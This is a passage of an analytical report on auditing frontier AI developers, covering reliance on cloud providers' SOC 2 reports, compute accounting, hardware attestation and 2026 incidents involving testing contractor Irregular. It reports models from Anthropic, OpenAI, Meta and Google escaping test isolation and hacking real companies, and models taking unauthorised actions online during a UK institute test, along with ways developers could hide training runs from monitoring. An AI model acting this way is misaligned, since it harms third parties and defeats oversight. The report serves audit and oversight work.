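Anthropic's announcements don't make clear whether the promise still stands. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, came out in February 2026, and the public list of versions that Anthropic (2023) started with the first policy had reached 3.3 by May 2026. The summaries of changes from 3.0 to 3.3 do not mention partners' environments, so an auditor has to check whether the policy in force contains the clause and should not cite the 2024 wording as current. Without the clause, an auditor in Illinois,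 who judges a developer against its own framework, would have to rely on more general promises about protecting weights.

Alongside version 2, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its security controls. Access to weights would be temporary and would need more than one person's authorisation. Anthropic also planned to audit its cloud environments regularly for incorrect settings and to use fake model weights as bait for intruders. Much of this is the responsibility of the cloud customer. Careful settings would help Anthropic meet the complementary customer controls listed by a cloud company, but would not show what the cloud company's own administrators did.

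A later amendment makes those administrators harder to classify. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 standard had to withstand. Its summary of the change does not mention the staff of compute providers. A technician at a rented data centre does not work for Anthropic but may have an insider's access to the machines. An auditor would need to decide whether the technician counts as an insider before deciding whether the standard required any protection against him.

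The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, also has guidelines for auditors of companies that develop and train AI models, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The guidelines advise an auditor to obtain any available SOC 2 type 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates or certificates under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The auditor should then confirm that the audits cover the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and that they take place at least once a year and include major changes such as a new model architecture.

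The check on training environments is the right one for the rented cluster, but the guideline does not explain what to do when someone else owns the training environment. A developer's own SOC 2 report could list the training environment as in scope while carving out the cloud company that runs it. An auditor who then marked the check as complete would have read the scope correctly but have no evidence about host administration, so the check has to cover the carve-out too.

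On the developer's side, the same guidelines tell auditors to check whether the developer's list of models is complete by comparing it with its training logs and deployment systems. This comparison could also reveal a copy of the weights on a cluster that nobody mentioned. The guidelines also tell auditors to review the logs of key management systems or the policies for changing keys.

To address the age of security reports, the AICPA is working with AIUC to offer SOC 2 examinations alongside AIUC-1, AIUC's certification for AI agents. Desai describes the arrangement, which includes new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would leave a shorter gap than an annual report. But the technical tests are of AI agents, and an agent could pass them all while running on machines whose administrators can copy its weights.

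### Weak and false reports

The steps above assume that the provider's auditor did the tests it described, but it may not have. The PCAOB's deficiency rates for group audits can't be applied to SOC 2 reports because they come from financial audits. A careful reader can find a small sample or a missing site in an honest report, but may find nothing wrong with a report whose sample was invented.

A 2026 dispute concerned this kind of failure at Delve, a start-up valued by investors at $300 million that sells software for preparing security audits. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, a former client accused Delve in anonymous articles of producing fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes the accusation as covering both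 SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and as including a claim that audit firms approved reports without proper testing. The articles' author, who used the pseudonym DeepDelver, also alleged in *Delve* that the company hosted public web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

Delve denies this. It says that independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor or use one from its network. In another statement, Delve said that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. None of these accounts establishes that the allegations are true. Inc. reports that some clients have announced they are moving to competitors, but a client might leave to protect its reputation whether or not the allegations are true.

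In the dispute, which remains unresolved, the accuser claimed that reports for different customers were identical, and Delve attributed the similarities to standard templates. Templates are a reasonable explanation for similar policies and test descriptions, but a worse one for identical details about what a tester found, such as the same dates or the same sampled employees at two companies. An auditor who suspects a template should therefore ask for the records behind a few sampled items. For example, a real test of a technician's visit leaves a date, a work order and a door log.

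Too many clean reports from one audit firm can also be a warning. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, argues that an absence of incidents across dozens of organisations should invite scrutiny. Suppose honest testing finds at least one exception in only a tenth of reports. The chance that 50 independent reports would all be clean is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The developer's auditor has only the compute provider's report, but can ask the firm that signed it how often its reports contain exceptions.

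The commentary also says that such practices are probably not the norm, though nobody can tell how widespread they are. This seems fair, since an accusation against one start-up does not show that a large cloud company's reports are false, and large cloud companies have many customers who read the reports and might notice a false one. The developer's auditor should still obtain the report directly from the cloud company or its auditor, confirm with the audit firm that it signed the report, and check the firm's licence. These checks take perhaps an hour and would expose a report forged in a real firm's name. To detect a real firm that signed without testing, the auditor needs the underlying records.

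IANS notes that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable for it. A developer therefore has a reason to want these checks apart from the audit.

### What one good report saves

Auditors can't practically ignore these reports and inspect a large cloud company's data centres themselves. If 1,000 customers each sent a team for two days a year, the company would have to escort about eight teams on every working day, and each team would be a new opportunity for someone to reach the machines. A thorough report by one competent firm would reduce the number of outsiders near the machines that hold the weights.

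Using a provider can also make the developer safer. The Financial Reporting Council observes that outsourcing may lower risk for a company that lacks the necessary expertise or systems. A young AI laboratory that built its own data centre might have better access to the evidence but weaker security.

This argument is strongest for controls that customers share. Thousands of customers depend on the same badge system, so one set of tests can serve them all. The argument is much weaker for a cluster that the cloud company installed for a single developer. No other customer needs to know who administers those machines, so testing them separately doesn't duplicate other work.

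The developer's auditor can therefore use the SOC 2 report for the shared controls and ask for extra tests of the dedicated ones. British and American standards both allow the provider's auditor to perform additional procedures for a customer's auditor. In the example, the cloud company's auditor already knows the site and has permission to enter. For a modest extra fee, it could check the full list of 2028 administrator logins to the developer's cluster against approved requests and send any exceptions to the developer's auditor.

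## Using a compute provider's records and hardware to check a developer

A compute provider can also help an auditor check a developer's claims. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it trained two large models in 2028 and no others. The developer's training logs may match this claim, but its own staff wrote them. The cloud company that rented out the chips has a separate record of how many it supplied and for how long, and it can send that record to the auditor without anyone visiting the developer. Financial auditors similarly ask banks to confirm a balance, but for AI developers the method is still mostly a proposal.

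### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks already check customers' identities and keep records for the authorities. A provider would protect the models on its machines, record how customers used them, check customers' claims, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Many later proposals build on this argument. The paper is about regulation, but an auditor could use the same records.

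An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions), and American providers to report foreign customers who trained models using that much computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order, the EU's AI Act and Britain's voluntary system all relied on developers' own figures for computing, with no independent technical way to check them. The Illinois Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, so an auditor there may have to find a way to check a developer's figure independently.

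Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they collect. The table follows their findings.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it | Whether the customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours of use, kept for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips were busy and working together | Possible, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
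| How busy each chip's processor and memory were | A closer estimate of the computing done | Possible, but probably at a cost in efficiency; only some providers collect it |
| Names, addresses and payment details | Which company rented the chips | Possible for much of it |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | What the customer was doing | Providers normally can't see these at all |

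The last row limits what an auditor can conclude from the others. A provider may know that 30,000 chips ran at full load for a month, but not whether they produced a chatbot or a model trained on virus genomes, or whether the developer ever ran its safety tests. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they install all the software themselves. On these servers, the provider can't easily measure how busy each chip was, although it still controls the network.

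Providers can sometimes infer what kind of work a customer is running from its pattern of activity. During a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and exchange data constantly, but send little to the internet. Researchers trained a classifier on a public set of more than 3,000 workloads and reported 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Classification would also be harder if a customer tried to disguise a run. An auditor can reasonably use a classifier to choose which jobs to ask about, but shouldn't base a conclusion on its labels.

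### How many chips a large training run needs

Billing records are better evidence of how much computing a customer did. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run that uses 40% of that capacity on average, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

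The developer would need about 96,000 chips to finish in 30 days (720 hours). Few customers rent close to that many, and a provider can identify those that do from its billing system alone.

The calculation is less reliable in the other direction, from chip-hours to operations, because it depends on a utilisation figure that the invoice doesn't contain. A customer invoiced for 69 million chip-hours would have performed 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation, which is below the threshold, but 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is above it. To determine whether the customer crossed the threshold, the auditor needs measurements of how busy the chips were.

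An auditor can still use an invoice to prove that a customer did not cross the threshold. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real training run reaches, 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, so a developer that used fewer in total can't have trained a model above the threshold on chips of this speed. The auditor has to use the fastest rate the chips can reach, because many chips perform more operations a second with less precise numbers.

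### When a developer splits a run

Suppose the developer instead divides the same run equally among three providers. Each one supplies about 32,000 chips for 30 days, or 23 million chip-hours, and sees a third of the threshold amount. Because 23 million is below 28 million, each provider could correctly certify that its customer can't have crossed the threshold on its chips, even though the developer crossed it using all three providers.

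Heim and colleagues respond that providers should look at the rate of computing as well as the total. A cluster of 32,000 chips could complete the whole run in 90 days, so its size alone gives the provider a reason to ask questions. They also argue that splitting a run across providers becomes impractical as models grow. If each new generation needs ten times as much computing and the threshold sits just above what the present one needs, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each of them, and there may not be that many.

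That argument works for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ needs only two providers. Distance between data centres is also becoming less of an obstacle. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these are small by leading developers' standards.

An auditor is in a better position than the providers to detect a run split across several of them. To detect it themselves, the providers would have to exchange commercially sensitive information about their customers, which could raise problems under competition law. With the developer's consent, its auditor can ask each provider how much compute the developer used and add up the totals, without the providers having to learn anything about each other.

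The auditor still needs to know who all the providers are, and the developer's own list might leave one out. A sensible check is to search the developer's accounts for payments to cloud companies, chip-rental firms and resellers. The search should also cover the accounts of the parent and its other subsidiaries, because a sister company could rent chips on the developer's behalf.

### Reconciling the records

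In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits" to support export controls. The audits would check how much capacity cloud companies supplied to their customers. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in place within about a year and rate its likely effectiveness as medium. They describe it as new and relatively invasive.

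A hypothetical developer rents all its chips from two providers. For each provider, the auditor collects three figures to compare: the hours recorded in the developer's workload log, in the provider's record of the chips it supplied, and on the invoices the developer paid.

| Millions of chip-hours in the year | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's log | 60 | 25 |
| Provider's record | 75 | 25 |
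| Paid invoices | 75 | 40 |

At Provider A, the developer paid for 15 million chip-hours that aren't in its log. The chips may have been idle, staff may not have logged failed jobs, or the developer may not have mentioned a run. At Provider B, the developer paid for 15 million more chip-hours than appear in either its log or the provider's record. The log and the record agree, so an auditor who compared only those two would miss the discrepancy. The developer may have paid for reserved chips that arrived late, which the auditor should be able to confirm from the contract and delivery dates. Otherwise, the provider's record may leave out a cluster.

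The 30 million unexplained hours could have produced 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, enough for an undeclared model above the threshold, but only 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. The auditor can't dismiss the gap on these figures, but Provider A's power readings might show that its 15 million hours were idle. Provider B's 15 million hours could then have produced at most 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the auditor could rule out a model above the threshold.

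If all the figures agreed, the auditor would have good evidence of the developer's total use at these two providers, but much less evidence that the developer described the work correctly. A log could list one large run as hundreds of small experiments, and the totals would still match. To test the descriptions, the auditor could check whether tens of thousands of chips exchanged data continuously for weeks, which small experiments wouldn't require.

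A checker can also re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and lists the data used between them. The checker starts from one saved copy, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the next copy. Repeating 1% of the run in the example would take about 690,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $1.4 million, more than the roughly $1 million at which Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire AAL-2 audit would start. Checking a few short segments would be more realistic.

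The provider's records can also help in the opening case, because providers meter the data that leaves a cluster and sometimes charge for it. Suppose the model weights occupy two terabytes and the developer's log lists four approved transfers of them, eight terabytes in total. If the provider metered 10.5 terabytes, the unexplained 2.5 terabytes would be enough for another complete copy. The provider can measure this volume even if it can't read the files. The comparison works best on a cluster that only trains models, because two terabytes could easily go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic of a cluster that also serves customers.

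### Clusters the developer owns

Several leading developers run their own data centres. When a developer owns its chips, an auditor has no outside provider to ask and no rental invoice to compare with the developer's log. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider that are effectively one company may collude on false reports, and suggest protecting whistleblowers and having regulators inspect directly.

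An auditor can still find some outside records, such as the chip seller's delivery counts and the electricity company's meter readings. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and the developer declares 50,000 chips at a site. Those chips could use at most about 50 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If the electricity company billed for 97, something else on the site used the rest, which could be another 46,000 chips. The auditor can't tell from the meter whether the power went to AI training or, say, a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings lead to false alarms.

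In principle, a developer could use such records to prove that it did not train a model above some size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method in which the developer accounts for every workload it ran and shows that none contributed to such a model. The developer also shows that these workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres, which leaves no room for a secret run.

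This requires very precise records at a large developer. A company with 500,000 chips has about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. If the auditor accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 44 million would be more than the 28 million needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would still take only 1.6% of the company's annual capacity. Few companies are likely to keep logs that accurate.

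The auditor can simplify the problem by looking for large blocks of time instead of adding up every hour. A 30-day run on 96,000 chips would occupy almost a fifth of this company's chips at once, unlike many short idle periods on machines in different buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so the groups can't readily train one model together. The auditor would then have to check the connections but could worry less about the hours.

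### How a chip reports on its own software

All these comparisons depend on records that people keep and could alter. Some chips can produce evidence of a different kind, called hardware attestation, which is a signed statement by a chip about the software and configuration it is running. It takes three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If someone changes even one character of the software, the hash will be completely different.
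2. **Signature.** The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signed report also includes a random number that the auditor has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. **Verification.** The auditor uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with the expected value for the approved software.

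Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys of this kind and starts only with firmware that has a valid signature, according to Ansari. A protected part of the machine's ordinary processor checks the chip's reports.

If the developer supplies the expected hash, a match shows only that the machine loaded the software the developer intended. To learn more, the auditor has to read the source code (or have a specialist read it), build the program from that code and calculate the hash independently. The auditor must repeat this for every update, and a mismatch may just mean that someone installed a security patch.

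### What a match proves

A match proves that a chip whose key the manufacturer has certified reported, at the time of the request, that it had loaded software with the expected hash. It doesn't show whether the software is safe, what data it processed, or what the machine did later. An auditor who wants evidence of operating effectiveness therefore needs reports from throughout the year. A match also provides no information about machines that weren't sent a request.

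This evidence could still fill the most serious gap in the rented cluster, which concerns the cloud company's separate team of machine administrators. If every machine regularly reported that it was running the right software with memory encryption on, the auditor would have evidence that did not depend on the administrators' word.

The auditor would instead have to trust the chip manufacturer, which creates the keys and writes much of the firmware. Attestation reduces the auditor's dependence on the administrators, but the auditor still relies on the cloud company and its landlord to secure the building, because someone who can open a machine has more ways to attack it than someone who can only log in. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such protected hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says it is unlikely to withstand every attack a state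 could mount.

The same hardware might also let the testing contractor in the opening case work without its own copy of the model, which would give the auditor one fewer place to check. The board describes an arrangement in which the developer and the contractor agree on a program that both can read. The developer supplies the model, the contractor supplies its secret test questions, and the protected machine gives them only the results.

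Attestation is more useful when the checker knows from other evidence how many chips the developer has and how long they ran. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), each signed certificate also records the number of chip-hours it covers, so the developer can then account for all its computing only by handing over every certificate. With 10,000 chips running for 30 days, the certificates should add up to 7.2 million chip-hours. If they add up to 6.5 million, the missing 700,000 could have produced at most 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, far too few for a model above the Illinois threshold.

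### Pilots and readiness

In April 2026, Ansari rated provider records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections as ready to deploy. He also considered workload classification deployable where customers cooperate, but judged that attestation of AI workloads still needed research and development before regulators could depend on it. One reason he gave, citing an earlier paper, was that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. This may have changed, so an auditor should check what the chips in the cluster can do.

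Companies have announced several attestation services in 2026, mostly to address a problem with existing arrangements, in which the cloud company that runs a machine also signs the statement that the machine is genuine. In May, Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) announced that Intel would check and sign the reports for one hosting service. Intel doesn't run those machines, but it makes their protected hardware, so it is vouching for its own product. In June, Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reported that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, would vouch for protected machines at Google Cloud as a third party. DigiCert developed the service with Google Cloud over a year, so an auditor should ask who pays for it.

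OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing software, then announced TRACE in August, an open format for recording which software ran and which policies governed it. A common format would save an auditor from learning a different one for each provider. All three announcements describe products, and none reports their use in an audit of an AI developer.

The largest deployment checks where chips are located. A chip can answer a signed message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald report a basic prototype on H100 chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict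 guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and checks their identity and location. That is about as many as the 30-day training run in the example needs.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. An auditor could use this to confirm that the chips are near the right city, but not that they are in the building a provider's report covers. The tool is also for enforcing export controls, and TechRadar's account mentions no check on what the chips are computing.

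Even this limited evidence can help with physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. An inspector who only read serial numbers could have missed such replicas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a running chip identify itself with its secret key.

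Other work is at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a machine learning conference, covers recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. It does not address whether the developer has an undeclared cluster, so an auditor would still need chip sales and payment records to check for one.

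Experts disagree widely about what such hardware can achieve. The UN board's estimates for a system that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Auditing a cooperative developer is much easier, because the auditor doesn't usually face a government as an adversary. But Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4, a level they did not consider feasible in January 2026. They want the leading developers to run pilots. A sensible plan for an Illinois audit in 2028 would be to rely mainly on billing and usage records, and to try attestation on one cluster where the auditor can also test the controls in the ordinary way.

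### Confidentiality and the provider's interests

Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' information confidential. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, raises the concern that governments could make providers look beyond usage figures and disclose customers' data. A provider that did this might lose customers, especially abroad, to competitors that didn't.

The objection is weaker for an audit than for government monitoring, because the records describe the developer and the developer can agree to release them. Most of the comparisons above also require only chip counts, hours, power and traffic volumes, not code or data. These figures can still be sensitive, since a sudden increase in chip-hours might reveal to a competitor that the developer had begun training its next model. The provider could send the auditor monthly totals and let the auditor examine daily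 figures only on the provider's premises. The provider would also have to remove information about other customers who share the same equipment, since the developer can't consent for them.

The developer should settle this in its contract with the provider, including how long the provider keeps the records. Providers usually keep invoices for years, but may delete detailed readings of power and chip activity much sooner. An auditor who asks in early 2029 about January 2028 could find that the provider has already deleted the only evidence of utilisation.

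A provider also has a commercial reason to please a large customer, and sometimes owns part of it. Heim and colleagues extend their warning about collusion to companies with close financial ties, and propose rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest spot checks on providers and a register of advanced chips, so that a provider couldn't hide a cluster by leaving it off its list.

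When a compute provider is independent of the developer, their opposing commercial interests give the auditor some protection against false billing records. The provider wants to charge for every hour, and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't receive, so each has a reason to correct the other's mistakes. To hide 20 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, the provider would have to give up $40 million or collect it some other way, and the auditor can look for such a payment in the developer's accounts. This protection is much weaker when both companies belong to the same group, because the money stays within the group either way.

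The developer's auditor can also check whether anyone has tested the provider's billing system, which a SOC 1 report may show. If the report shows that the provider's auditor compared a sample of invoices with the chips supplied, the developer's auditor has some reason to trust the hours billed. The report may not cover readings of power and chip activity, because these don't normally affect a bill. The developer's auditor would then have to ask the provider how it collects the readings and who can change them.

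## Incidents in which developers relied on a testing contractor

In 2026, models from four developers reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed, and broke into the systems of real companies. Irregular, a Tel Aviv testing contractor formerly called Pattern Labs, ran the environments. ComplexDiscovery reports that a funding round in September 2025 valued Irregular at $450 million.

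The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company to find a hidden piece of information. Developers remove some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do. Protecting outsiders then depends heavily on isolating the test machines from the internet, and this isolation failed.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began its review two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It checked 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six runs dated from April.

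Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

According to the post, all three incidents involved Irregular's environment. Irregular chose the fictional target in the most serious incident, and Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

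It is less clear who was supposed to block internet access. The July post blamed both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned only a misconfiguration inside a third-party environment. A misconfiguration suggests that Irregular was responsible for blocking the connection and did it badly. A misunderstanding could mean that each company thought the other had dealt with it, or that Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access. An auditor would check the contract and the setup instructions, but the companies' accounts quote neither.

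Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also accepts that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. These checks were needed even though Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, because the prompt didn't disconnect the machine.

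In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports this criticism, because the review began only after a competitor's disclosure. Still, Anthropic found and publicly disclosed intrusions that nobody had complained about.

Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions it but does not identify who built the test environment, who was responsible for isolating it or what Anthropic had checked. Those details would be needed to blame a contractor or determine which premise of the reliance argument failed.

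### OpenAI, Meta and Google

The other developers appear to have learned of their cases from Irregular, which says it told all the affected laboratories in late July. OpenAI (2026) gives July 29 as the date the company learned of its case. OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during tests that were supposed to be isolated, and the company disclosed this on August 4. This case is separate from the Hugging Face incident.

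Meta's case became public on August 5. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach the same day and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cause lay in the same evaluation environment. Meta's reported statement doesn't mention when the test took place or whether Meta had checked the isolation itself.

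On August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about containment, anomaly detection and how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. It makes sense to ask a developer these questions even when a contractor made the mistake, because the developer supplies the model and can set the conditions for testing it.

During Google's tests in May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but confirmed it publicly only on September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google's explanation, in the passage Willison quotes, was that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

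Google made sure that the three companies knew, according to a statement by its head of security engineering in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified the authorities. But Google's reason for not telling the public concerns only the model's behaviour. The isolation had failed in Google's test as it had in the others, and an auditor would have needed to know about that failure whether or not Gemini stopped.

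| Developer | Date of the tests | When and how the developer learned | Public disclosure | Time from learning to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | July 23–24, from its own review | July 30 | About a week |
| OpenAI | Not given | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 | Six days |
| Meta | Not given | Late July, according to Irregular | August 5 | Probably about a week |
| Google | May | End of July, apparently from Irregular | September 18 | About seven weeks |

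The delay between a failure and its discovery was much longer, around three months in Anthropic's earliest case. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault during that time. If an auditor had only asked the two companies in June whether the tests were isolated, both could have given the same wrong answer in good faith.

### The contractor's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the public disclosures by its customers stem from the same issue, which arose in a single test scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, but their usual background check missed a little-known website that already used it. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model stayed there, but in a handful it targeted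 the real website instead.

This explains why several developers' models attacked the same website, but not everything that Anthropic reported. Anthropic describes three scenarios, all of which involved an unintended internet connection, but mentions a coincidence of names in only one. A better check on names might therefore have protected one company, but the models would still have had internet access. Irregular acknowledges that most of the problems it found were due to internet access controls.

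Irregular also explains why it was slow to notice. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the logs are full of attacks because attacking is the purpose of the exercise. Ordinary monitoring tools flag much of the permitted activity as suspicious. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These conditions make an improper attack hard to spot in a log, but a tester can check for an open internet connection before the simulation starts.

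Anthropic's rate is in the same range, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although its review may have included tests that Irregular didn't run. Both rates measure how often a model attacked a real organisation, but the isolation failed much more often. For example, if a machine was connected to the internet for 1,000 runs and the model misused the connection in one of them, the isolation failed 1,000 times.

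The incidents also don't show how often testing contractors fail, because nobody has counted the contracts under which nothing went wrong. Google's silence until September suggests that some failures may never become public. Since all four developers used the same contractor and, by the contractor's account, ran into the same underlying problem, the cases are closer to one observation than to four.

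### Which premises failed

The case for relying on another organisation's control depends on evidence that the control worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not mention anyone testing the isolation before the incidents. The developers appear to have accepted the contractor's description of its environment or assumed that it was isolated.

In Anthropic's case, at least two of the five premises did not hold. The control failed for part of the period, because internet access was open in some tests between April and July. Anthropic's own matching controls also failed, since Anthropic neither confirmed the setup nor noticed the intrusions as they happened. If the misunderstanding was about who was supposed to block the connection, there may never have been a working control to rely on.

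For OpenAI, Meta and Google, the premise about the period clearly failed. The record is too thin to tell whether their own controls also failed. They heard about the problem from Irregular, which suggests that their monitoring missed it, but they may not have received the logs, or may have agreed that Irregular would monitor them. OpenAI later promised to set expectations for monitoring and for when to stop a test, so the earlier arrangements for both probably had gaps.

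The premise about a competent and independent tester applies to whoever tests the isolation, and Irregular could not independently judge its own network. Four leading developers probably hired Irregular for its skill at testing models, but that skill did not make it an independent tester of the isolation.

### Would an assurance report have found the fault?

If Irregular had sent its customers a SOC 2 type 2 report for the first half of 2026, the report would typically have focused on protecting customers' models and data from intruders. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data, so the report could have been favourable and accurate while models in the test environments were attacking unrelated parties.

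The report would have been useful only if it listed the test environments and included a control over their outgoing connections. The developer's auditor could have checked whether it did. Even then, the contractor's auditor might have examined the settings of only a few environments, and Irregular varies those settings between experiments. With new tests every few days, a result showing no problems in March would be weak evidence about a test in May.

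A direct test would very probably have found the fault. Before the model starts, the tester tries to contact an outside server from the machine the model will use, with the same settings. If the server receives anything, the isolation has failed. Anthropic describes the route its models took as "an open path", so this test should have exposed it, provided someone ran it in the affected environments and tried every kind of connection the model could use.

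Sampling would be risky even for direct tests. Suppose a contractor has 200 setups and four of them are open to the internet. An auditor who tests 25 at random has a 58% chance of missing all four. A computer can easily test all 200 before every run and block the run if any message gets out. It can also record each test, which would give the auditor evidence of operating effectiveness for the whole year.

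Reading transcripts would have been far less efficient than testing the connection. An auditor who read 60 randomly chosen transcripts from Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.26% chance of finding one of the six intrusions, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Other transcripts may have shown harmless contact with the internet, which would improve the odds of discovering the connection, but testing it would still be much quicker.

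Controls against accidental internet access do not help when the tester grants access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did this in an evaluation that began on July 25, to let models download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt limited which systems the models could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not specify how they could use the open internet. Models from two developers then took unauthorised actions there.

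The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on August 3. An isolation test would have been pointless because the relevant controls were the monitoring and the limits on what the models could do. The monitoring detected the activity within days, much sooner than three months, but the models had already acted by then.

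### The Hugging Face incident as a contrast

A developer that runs every test itself instead of using contractors can still have unsound isolation, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the Hugging Face attack to internal evaluations. OpenAI's technical report confirms that these evaluations ran in the company's own research environment. Some of the software came from another company, but OpenAI hosted it.

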